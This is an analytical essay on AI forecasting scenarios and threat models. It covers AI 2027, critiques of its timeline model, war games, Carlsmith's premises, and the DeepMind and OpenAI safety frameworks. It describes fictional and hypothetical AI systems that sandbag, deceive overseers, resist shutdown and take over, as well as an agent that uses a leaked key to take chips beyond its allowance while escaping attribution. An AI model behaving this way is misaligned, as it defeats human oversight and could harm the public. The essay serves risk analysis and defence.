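Misalignment in the storyline comes from how OpenBrain trains its systems. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but outside a few areas where claims are easy to check, a statement that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. The automated telephone agent that cut off difficult callers had the same problem on a smaller scale.

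In March 2027, OpenBrain lets Agent-3 reason in long strings of numbers instead of written text. This makes the system more capable, but staff can no longer read its reasoning. By September, training has left Agent-4 with drives to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It plans to build a successor that serves those drives.

Weaker systems find the first signs of trouble with Agent-4. When they add random noise to it, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Monitoring tools also suggest that it often processes ideas about deception and takeover. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

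*AI 2027* presents all this as one specific hypothesis on a question without a consensus. It adds that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more hopeful. The danger in September therefore depends on an assumed breakthrough in March as well as on speed. Planners could test the effect of that breakthrough by keeping the same multipliers but leaving the reasoning readable.

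### Two changed votes

In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks the concerns about Agent-4. OpenBrain and the government set up a joint committee to decide whether the company should keep using the system. The storyline then splits into two endings.

In the race ending, *AI 2027* has the committee vote 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests, and senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. In 2029, the United States and China agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, but the AIs design it to serve their own goals. The new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

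In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about the same research. The copies' contradictory lies give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English and speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president transfers most of its American rivals' computing power to the company. By January 2028, researchers have an aligned system.

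Although only two votes separate the endings, the authors don't necessarily consider them equally likely. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible, and then wrote the slowdown ending by working out what would most likely have kept people in control. They don't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. In July 2026, co-author Thomas Larsen backed a much slower path, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as taking "maybe a decade or so".

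Even in the slowdown ending, the leading system makes algorithmic research 200 times faster by February 2028, so the two endings can't show how a plan would fare if AI improved slowly. They do include a take-off with well-behaved systems, which the current British set lacks, but only after a narrow escape and about three months of unusually successful safety research.

The AI Futures Project later wrote a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. Both changes are worth testing, ideally one at a time.

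### Grading the first year

Precise predictions allow forecasters to check their work. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the storyline's pace. This figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group considers a less direct sign of what AI can do, so it prefers the lower figure.

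The average combines very different results. The storyline predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, up from 72% at the time of the prediction. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

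The grade for the time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model that matched the storyline, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on their website, which contained an error.

The weakest result concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, on which the rest of the storyline depends. After AI Futures Project published the storyline, METR released a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The group now thinks its estimate of the speed-up for early 2025 was too high. Its revised estimate for the end of 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

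In the storyline, the multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR reportedly found a doubled pace at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, which is in the right range, but Anthropic itself reported no sustained doubling, which is evidence against the prediction.

A good grade for the 2025 predictions would be only weak evidence that the 2027 predictions are right, because the authors based their predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends, and the feedback loop in their scenario starts to dominate only after that. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some were already true when they published, including that developers write documents specifying how their models should behave.

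The storyline also has no incident in 2026 comparable to the attack on Hugging Face. Even in September 2027, Agent-4 avoids anything dramatic because it gains more by appearing loyal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less capable and much less discreet. An agency that had prepared only for Agent-4 would have had little reason to expect such an attack.

### A date that keeps moving

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers about when Kokotajlo and Lifland expected human-level AI. They explain in a footnote that 2027 was roughly their most likely year, but their median dates were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think there is an even chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2030.

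In July 2025, the authors announced changes to their model that made its median forecast a year and a half later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when coding would be fully automated was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The estimates then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The change was partly due to a switch to a newer version of METR's time-horizon tests. In a later update, AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

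Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, and these ones do so publicly. But a median that moves a year and a half in each direction within about a year is a poor basis for a fixed deadline. A ministry that needed three years to prepare would do better to start from the range of dates and decide how late it could accept being ready.

### The dispute over the timeline model

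The main published criticism concerns the model behind the 2027 date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), compares the model's code with its written explanation. About 40% of the model's probability went to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, as in the OECD's fast scenario. On the model's curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

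The model stops following the curve once AI reaches the level of a "superhuman coder", so it never uses an infinite horizon. But the curve still puts very different thresholds close together in time. One forecaster set the threshold at tasks that take a person 1.5 months, and Lifland set it at ten years. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the curve reaches the lower threshold after about 29 months and the higher one after about 37. Making the tasks 80 times longer therefore adds only eight months, whereas it would add more than two years if each doubling took a steady 4.5 months.

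The model's starting point also has surprisingly little effect on its forecast. According to titotal, when a Reddit user lowered the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

The critique identifies three further problems:

- The model assumes a research speed-up that, projected backwards, makes current AI progress about 66% faster than in 2022. One of its forecasters had estimated 3–30%.
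- The authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.
- The curve the authors showed to the public did not come from the model. Lifland agreed that it was unrepresentative.

To show how little one can conclude from METR's 11 data points, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters. Both fit the data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

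Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the errors, removed one argument and offered titotal a $500 reward, but rejected the broader conclusion. He argued that no data exist yet for some of the most important parts of the process, so forecasters must either use judgement or leave those parts out. An updated version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with a roughly 25–40% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. Lifland estimated that this chance would stay above 10% even without the disputed curve.

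Other commentators took positions in between. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of titotal's work but objects that it sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of imperfect models, even though its author had found the accelerating curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero. *My AI Predictions for 2027* offers a checkable rival forecast that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027.

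The criticism seriously weakens the model as evidence for a date. Lifland is right that forecasters cannot avoid judgement, but a simulation makes judgement look like measurement when readers can't easily see which numbers the forecasters chose. The test is also fair, because the forecasters made predictive accuracy their stated goal.

It weakens the storyline's use as a stress test much less. A regulator can check whether its testing plan would still work under a tenfold speed-up without accepting a date for the speed-up. In fact, titotal recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI, and planners use scenarios to find such plans.

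### Role-played exercises

In a role-played exercise, organisers set up a situation and players decide what happens next. Players can react in ways a lone author would not have thought of, and they have to deal with opponents who are trying to win.

Intelligence Rising is a game in which teams act as governments and leading AI companies. They choose what to research, whom to cooperate with and how much to spend on safety, while facilitators apply the rules and introduce events. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games played over four years. They found that races between players were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were fragile, that cybersecurity was critical, and that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

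The research organisation RAND developed its "Day After" exercises in the 1990s, first for nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes a version about cyberattacks, set during a crisis in the Persian Gulf in 2000. Participants from government and industry acted as senior advisers. They responded to the crisis and then its escalation, and returned to the present to recommend what the government should do before such a crisis could happen. RAND has since adapted the format to advanced AI.

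The AI Futures Project's tabletop games are closer to its storyline, *AI 2027*. Participants play political leaders, AI companies and the AI systems themselves, starting around when AI begins to automate AI research. The group says on its main page that about 25 such exercises informed the storyline, but in *AI 2027*'s list of contributions it refers to more than a dozen, with hundreds of participants.

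| Exercise | Fixed in advance | Decided by the players |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | The available technologies and the rules for developing them | Research priorities, alliances and responses to events |
| Day After | The crisis and how it escalates | Advice during the crisis and policy changes beforehand |
| AI Futures Project's games | The starting situation, with AI research about to accelerate | The actions of governments, companies and AI systems |

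An outcome that follows from a game's rules is not evidence about the world. Suppose alignment fails in a game whenever a player rolls a one or a two on a six-sided die. In 43 games, alignment would fail about 14 times, entirely because of the rule the designer chose. Playing more games would give a more precise estimate of the die's odds, but not of the real chance that alignment fails.

A game's rules can also shape its results in less visible ways. If the first team to build advanced AI gets a large reward, players will race. If one person plays the AI systems and has secret instructions to gain power, the other players will probably face a deceptive AI. The organisers might have good reasons for each choice, but they would need evidence from outside the game to defend it.

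Players' choices provide some information, especially when the rules do not force those choices. If several groups of experienced officials fail to work out who can order an AI company to shut down its systems, the real government may not know either. Staff can then check the law. Games are a good way to find such questions, and the answers do not depend on how realistic the game was.

Players are still a weak guide to what real leaders would do, because they risk neither their careers nor their countries. The Intelligence Rising lessons are also limited because they rely on the facilitators' experience of running the games, without a comparison group playing under different rules. A useful test would keep the players similar and randomly vary one rule, such as whether each team can see the others' spending on safety.

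Storylines and games can also seem to confirm each other when they share assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues used their games to write the storyline, and later players may have read it before playing. If those players race towards superintelligence, their behaviour adds little independent support for the plot.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the longer story is true only if the added detail is also true. People often judge the longer story more likely anyway, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

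*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1983) showed that added detail can make an event seem more likely, even to professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it, but both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

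A simplified version of the race ending has five steps:

1. AI automates coding in 2027.
2. AI research then becomes at least ten times faster.
3. People can no longer read the leading system's reasoning.
4. The system begins to work against its developer.
5. The developer keeps using it despite the warning signs.

If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the whole story is unlikely even though each step seems likely. If the first step's chance is only 30%, which is within the range of the updated timeline model, the total falls to about 12%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody has good estimates for the later steps.

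In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones, but that working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even when that hypothesis is unlikely.

A low probability for one exact path does not show that the danger is small, because other paths may lead to the same outcome. If five independent routes to a loss of control each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* and dismiss the risk make the opposite mistake to readers who find the story convincing and expect it to happen. To estimate the risk, forecasters have to consider all the routes they can identify and allow for others they have missed.

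### What experiments show

Using several scenarios does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. The exercise raised the probabilities they gave to many of those futures, so that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts who drew on many different ideas were especially susceptible, although they were usually the better forecasters.

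Open-minded experts who can think of a plausible route to every outcome may overestimate the probability of each. This is awkward for scenario planners, who hope to encourage open-mindedness, among other things. Organisers can make participants adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100%, which makes the estimates consistent, although they may still be wrong.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, compared scenario planning with conventional strategic-planning tools in an experiment. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same options in different words, and improved their measure of decision quality. Framing bias can lead people to prefer a worse option, so reducing it is useful, but a controlled exercise can't show whether an organisation would make better decisions over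 several years.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues studied how practitioners evaluated transport investments before and after using scenarios. The experts' confidence did not generally rise or fall. They tended to favour an investment more after seeing it do well in a scenario, and less after seeing it do badly. After using several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible investments.

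The preference for flexible investments is useful under deep uncertainty, because they keep their value in more futures. The other result gives scenario authors a lot of influence. If experts favour whatever works in the scenario they are given, an agency that reads only *AI 2027* will probably favour measures suited to a take-off in a single leading company. Officials who had also read about a future with slow progress and frequent, moderately harmful accidents might spend the same money differently.

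Nobody has measured whether detailed storylines and role-played exercises better prepare people for a real AI crisis. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that writing out the whole story helped them notice important questions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe their game exposes players to the complexity of AI governance. Both claims are plausible, but they come from people assessing their own work. The storyline's large readership shows that it held people's attention, but not that it improved their judgement.

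An organisation could test the effect on its own staff at little cost. Everyone would first privately estimate the chance of several outcomes and divide a fixed budget among precautions. Half would then read one detailed storyline, while the other half worked through a set of contrasting storylines. Everyone would then repeat the estimates and the budget. If the first group became much more confident in their storyline's outcome without learning any new evidence, managers should keep the questions the storyline raised but return to the original probabilities.

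## How a scenario assumption differs from a threat model

A scenario author may simply suppose that an AI system exceeds its permissions and ask what happens next. A threat modeller has to show how the system would do so, because engineers will use the explanation to choose defences. Readers can easily mistake the scenario *AI 2027* for a threat model because it explains step by step how an AI system comes to work against its developer.

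### Threat modelling in security

Security engineers usually start from something worth protecting, called the asset. They ask who might attack it, what weakness the attacker could use, and what steps lead from the weakness to the harm. A defence is anything that blocks one of those steps. On a hospital's booking website, for example, the asset might be patients' records and the attacker a thief. If the login page allows unlimited guesses, the thief can run a program that tries common passwords until one works, then download the records. Locking an account after five wrong guesses blocks an early step.

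The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, by 15 practitioners, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. To answer the first question, engineers identify the system's users, active components, data and trust boundaries, according to course material from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. A trust boundary is a point, such as the login page, where information or commands pass between parts with different levels of trust.

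According to Tufts University, threat modelling typically produces a prioritised list of security improvements. Engineers therefore need some idea of which threats matter most, though a rough ranking may be enough.

The word "threat" causes confusion. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines it as an action that can cause harm, but notes that some security specialists use it to mean the attacker. Under the first definition, calling an AI model a threat is incomplete without saying what the model would do.

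### How AI safety researchers adapted it

A website's engineers can inspect the system they are defending, but AI safety researchers often have to model systems that nobody has built. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah therefore divides an AI threat model into a development model of how people would build a very powerful system and a risk model of how that system would lead to catastrophe. Both models have to describe the same kind of system. A danger identified in a program with explicitly written goals, for example, may not exist in one that learns from text. Shah wrote that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either model.

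*Clarifying AI X-risk*, a 2022 review by DeepMind researchers, sorts the best-known threat models for existential catastrophe by technical cause and by the path to disaster. The technical causes are specification gaming, as with the telephone agent, and goal misgeneralisation, as with the dishwasher robot. The path can involve a system that seeks power to achieve its goal, or interactions between many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

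The team then looked for a threat model its own members could agree on. They asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. In their answer, developers train a large model with human feedback, and the model acquires a goal they did not intend. It seeks power and hides this during training, while important people fail to understand the warnings.

The team assumed the catastrophe would happen, so its answer does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is. A threat model can therefore start from an assumption, as a scenario does. But the team assumed only the outcome and still had to argue for how it would come about.

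### Carlsmith's six premises

Some threat models do include probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy.

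| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
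| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader who now considers the first premise certain but keeps the other original figures would get about 8%.

With separate premises, people can see where they disagree and look for evidence on one step at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes this approach to claims closely related to Carlsmith's. The combined probability is much less useful. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises. He also warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate the later ones, and that catastrophe could come by routes the premises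 leave out.

DeepMind's companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, praises Carlsmith's breakdown but finds it hard to turn into concrete research questions, partly because he does not explain how developers would come to build such systems. It also suggests that a long list of premises may make the overall probability too low, since people hesitate to assign nearly 100% to any premise.

Carlsmith's case for worrying about misalignment does not depend on rapid self-improvement, which is not one of its six premises. He says he relies on it less than some earlier writers do, though he accepts that faster progress would leave less time to correct failures.

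When a planner assumes part of the path in the table, only the remaining premises affect the probability. A scenario that opens after the trillion-dollar damage in premise 4 has two steps left, so on Carlsmith's figures the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. The planner is free to start there, but the 38% is not an estimate for the real world, because it assumes that the first four premises are true.

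### One research agent in both tools

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run experiments on a fixed number of chips, and the agent uses more than it is allowed.

A planner at a regulator could turn this into a scenario by supposing that agents at several companies have done it for two weeks before anyone notices. The regulator's plan relies on companies reporting serious incidents within three days, so it fails when the companies don't know an incident has happened. The planner might then propose that companies keep activity records for outside inspectors to check. The plan has this weakness regardless of how the agents got the chips, as long as they stayed hidden for that long.

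The company's security engineer cannot leave the method open. The assets are the chips and the access keys that control them, and the adversary is the agent. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for very capable AI, recommend treating a model much like an untrusted insider, such as an employee who has legitimate access but might abuse it. One path would be:

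1. The agent's experiment needs more chips than its allowance.
2. Training has rewarded finished experiments, so the agent looks for a way around the limit.
3. It finds an engineer's access key in an old log file.
4. It uses the key to start work on other chips.
5. Monitoring software attributes the work to the engineer.

Keys that expire after an hour would break the path at step 4, and software that flags work started while the engineer is off duty would break it at step 5. The company could also check that each experiment fits its allowance, but this would remove only one of the agent's reasons to look for extra chips.

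The engineer can test the path by planting a decoy key, giving the agent too few chips and watching what it does. If the agent never used the key in 300 independent trials, the engineer could be about 95% confident that it would use such a key less than 1% of the time under those conditions. This would be good evidence against the proposed path, but it would not rule out others, such as the agent persuading a second agent with a larger allowance to run the experiment.

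The same result would not refute the planner's scenario, because the planner never claimed that the event would happen. A critic would have to show that the scenario contradicts itself, could not happen, or is useless, for example because every plan does equally well in it.

The planner and the engineer also need different details. The regulator's plan depends on how long the behaviour stays hidden, while the engineer needs to know which file contained the key. Naming the file in the scenario would make it more vivid but less probable, and wouldn't improve the test. Similarly, in 2022 DeepMind's researchers wanted their threat model to be detailed enough to be useful but not so detailed that it was likely to be wrong.

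The cause matters more to the engineer too. Shah and colleagues sort risks into four areas according to which defences would help:

- **Misuse:** an employee told the agent to take the chips.
- **Misalignment:** the agent knew that its developer did not intend it to take them.
- **Mistake:** the agent did not realise that taking them would cause harm.
- **Structural risk:** the harm came from several people, companies or systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

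"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" sets out a plan that relies on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most mistakes. The plan leaves out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions. A scenario planner who is testing a reporting rule can leave the cause of an AI failure open if the rule would fail in the same way whatever the cause.

### Five meanings of "speculative"

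Critics often call AI scenarios speculative, a word that covers at least five separate objections. As of late 2026, some of these objections apply to parts of each assumption.

| Objection | Unintended behaviour | Rapid self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| It has no precedent | Agents have attacked outsiders without permission, but none has caused a national disaster | AI speeds up some AI research, but nobody has observed acceleration that sustains itself |
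| It has no stated mechanism | Training can reward cheating, and the habit can spread | Better AI does more research, which produces better AI |
| Nobody can test it | Researchers can test conduct, but hidden goals are much harder to detect | Researchers could measure the feedback, but companies hold most of the data |
| It is improbable | Small incidents are close to certain, but experts disagree about catastrophe | Estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration |
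| It needs a long chain of steps | Exceeding a permission takes few steps, while Carlsmith's catastrophe takes six | The feedback has few steps, but each must continue despite scarce chips and harder problems |

Lack of precedent is a poor reason to reject either assumption. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not wait for an example, so they had to rule out the danger by theoretical analysis. For less severe harms, the DeepMind team generally prefers to release technology in stages and fix problems as they appear. It accepts that some precautions taken against severe harms before the evidence is clear will prove unnecessary or unworkable.

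A missing mechanism is a much bigger problem for a threat model than for a scenario. The regulator could learn from the hidden use of chips without knowing how it happened, but without that knowledge the engineer would have had nothing to block. Shah and colleagues use a similar test to set priorities, concentrating on risks whose necessary capabilities they can foresee and leaving novel risks from superintelligence to future work.

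"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" treats rapid self-improvement much as a scenario planner would. It assumes that a runaway feedback loop is plausible and concludes that people might have very little time to react, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work. It also assumes that capabilities will not jump far ahead of inputs such as computing power and research effort, even if progress is fast by the calendar. If the second assumption were wrong, testing each generation of AI might give little warning about the next.

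The strongest objection to including hidden goals in a scenario is that researchers have no reliable test for them. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability research will eventually provide one, but in 2025 they considered the research too immature. Planners can still include hidden goals, but they should not present a clean test record as evidence for or against them.

The objection that a scenario relies on a long chain of assumptions is fairer when the scenario combines unintended behaviour with rapid self-improvement than when it assumes only one of them. The British Take-Off scenario depends on AI development accelerating, systems having hidden goals and operators failing to notice those goals. A critic can reasonably doubt that all three will happen together while accepting that agents will exceed their permissions.

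### OpenAI's test for tracking a risk

An AI developer also has to decide which possible dangers deserve regular testing and prepared safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for what it calls a Tracked Category:

- **Plausible:** somebody can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the capability that creates the danger.
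- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it from following.

The first two criteria exclude risks that are speculative because they have no stated mechanism or because nobody can test for them. None of the criteria requires a precedent, a minimum probability or a short chain of steps, so "plausible" here means that someone can describe a path to the outcome, however unlikely.

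Rapid self-improvement meets OpenAI's criteria. The company sets its highest threshold, "Critical", at fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The doubled pace that METR reportedly found at Anthropic was well below this fivefold pace. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

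OpenAI puts acting for long periods without direction, replicating independently and undermining safeguards in a lower group called Research Categories because they do not meet its criteria for tracked categories. It says the threat models for autonomous action and replication are not yet mature enough. It still requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches a high level in a tracked category and can also act autonomously for long periods.

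That ranking was easier to defend in April 2025 than after the summer of 2026. Agents have since attacked real targets without instructions, while no one has yet observed self-sustaining acceleration. Investigators still cannot say how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, which is a fair reason for caution. But a company that waits for a good measure may leave a demonstrated behaviour in the lower group for too long.

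Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, objects more broadly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the criteria cover only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The only technical reason Mowshowitz can find for this change is the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts the purpose of the requirement but doubts that it excludes persuasion, since people might not want to undo the harm once a system had persuaded them.

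OpenAI's legal obligations seem to have produced a different list of risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, includes both loss of control and harmful manipulation on its contents page.

OpenAI also uses a different standard of proof once it tracks a danger. Somebody has to argue that there is a path to harm before the company starts tracking it, but after that the company may act because it cannot show that a model is below the threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its forthcoming Astra model.

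### Whether scenarios can avoid probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numbers such as Carlsmith's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

Human extinction caused by AI has no close parallel, so forecasters cannot estimate its risk from past cases the way car insurers do. Astronomers have a reliable theory that lets them estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones, but no comparable theory exists for the technology and politics on which AI risk depends. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction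 from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A forecaster with a good track record can still be wrong about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that this person was worse than someone who always gave the true probability.

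Their objection is partly political. They believe that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't count as one. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against using a single number to justify a costly policy, and Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% supports it. It is weaker as an argument against restrictions, because their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk is also a judgement about an unprecedented situation. As a reader commented under their essay, uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides.

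Scenario planners can reply that they don't need the disputed probabilities, because the regulator's reporting rule fails in the hidden-chips scenario whether that scenario has a 1% or a 40% chance of happening. This reply works if planners only want to find weaknesses, but they still have to choose which scenarios to write.

The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of its scenarios is outside the scope of its work. But for its first edition it removed any combination it judged "implausible or incoherent". A future is incoherent if its parts don't fit together, but calling it implausible is at least partly a judgement about likelihood. The Office also says in its 2026 findings that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030.

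No scenario author can entirely avoid such judgements. British officials, for example, reasonably left alien landings out of their AI scenarios. But deciding that a future is worth testing is much easier than giving it a probability, and people who disagree about the probability may still agree on the test. Authors could make their judgements easier to challenge by publishing whether each combination they left out was incoherent, unlikely or unhelpful.

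Likelihood matters again when a planner has to decide whether to pay for a precaution. Suppose a hospital group could spend £10 million on a booking system that works without AI, and that this would prevent a £500 million loss in a severe scenario. Considering only that benefit, the system is worth buying if the chance of the scenario is above 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. If the system would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4%. Managers need to agree only on whether the probability is above the threshold, not on its exact value.

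The backup would also help during an ordinary computer failure, so the scenario doesn't have to be as likely to justify paying for it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies with this kind of wider use. A team trained only to shut down rogue AI agents would have few other uses, so the case for paying for it depends much more on how likely the scenario is.

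## Warning signs and contingency plans

Some precautions are worth having but too expensive to keep in force all the time. A hospital could pay clerks to check every change its scheduling agent makes, but in most weeks they would find nothing. It could instead write a contingency plan, which sets out how staff will know if the agent starts to go wrong and what they will do.

A usable plan has a warning sign, a threshold, an action and a named person who decides. The hospital's warning sign might be appointments that the agent cancels without a clinical reason. If there are more than five in a day, the duty manager restricts the agent to suggesting timetable changes. The threshold prevents arguments about whether six cancellations are a lot, and naming the manager makes it less likely that everyone who notices will assume someone else is dealing with the problem.

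### Finding signs in a scenario

Planners can find warning signs by working back through a scenario, looking for early, observable events that would be unlikely in the others. Widespread job losses would be a poor sign of the British Take-Off scenario because they also happen in Transformation Economy. A sharp increase in the pace of AI progress would be a better one because it happens in none of the other four. The Government Office for Science asks policymakers what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving towards.

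Some events give no useful warning. The office divides the sudden shocks that planners should test for into three types:

- A policy that people expected to work fails. Agreed safety checks could fail, for example, because nobody can test a general system in every possible use.
- A trend that people expected to continue stops. For example, a newcomer overtakes the big technology companies and they don't catch up.
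- Something happens that people did not expect. For example, the whole world supports common safety standards for the industry.

The last example is good news, but it could still upset a plan, such as one to build an expensive national testing centre. For each shock, planners ask how conditions in their field would change, what preparation would help, and whether any scenario would become more likely.

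A shock can also be a warning sign. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, for example, each scenario is both an acute crisis and a signpost.

### Seven indicators of losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed warning signs for loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow "indications and warning", a method US intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as military build-ups. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to look for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

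| Indicator | What the AI system does | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues misaligned goals while appearing aligned | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented justifications |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour that changes with how easily a person is influenced |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
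| Self-preservation | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Hidden errors, old behaviour returning after a safety update |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, tools or data beyond its limits | Unusual permission requests or network connections |
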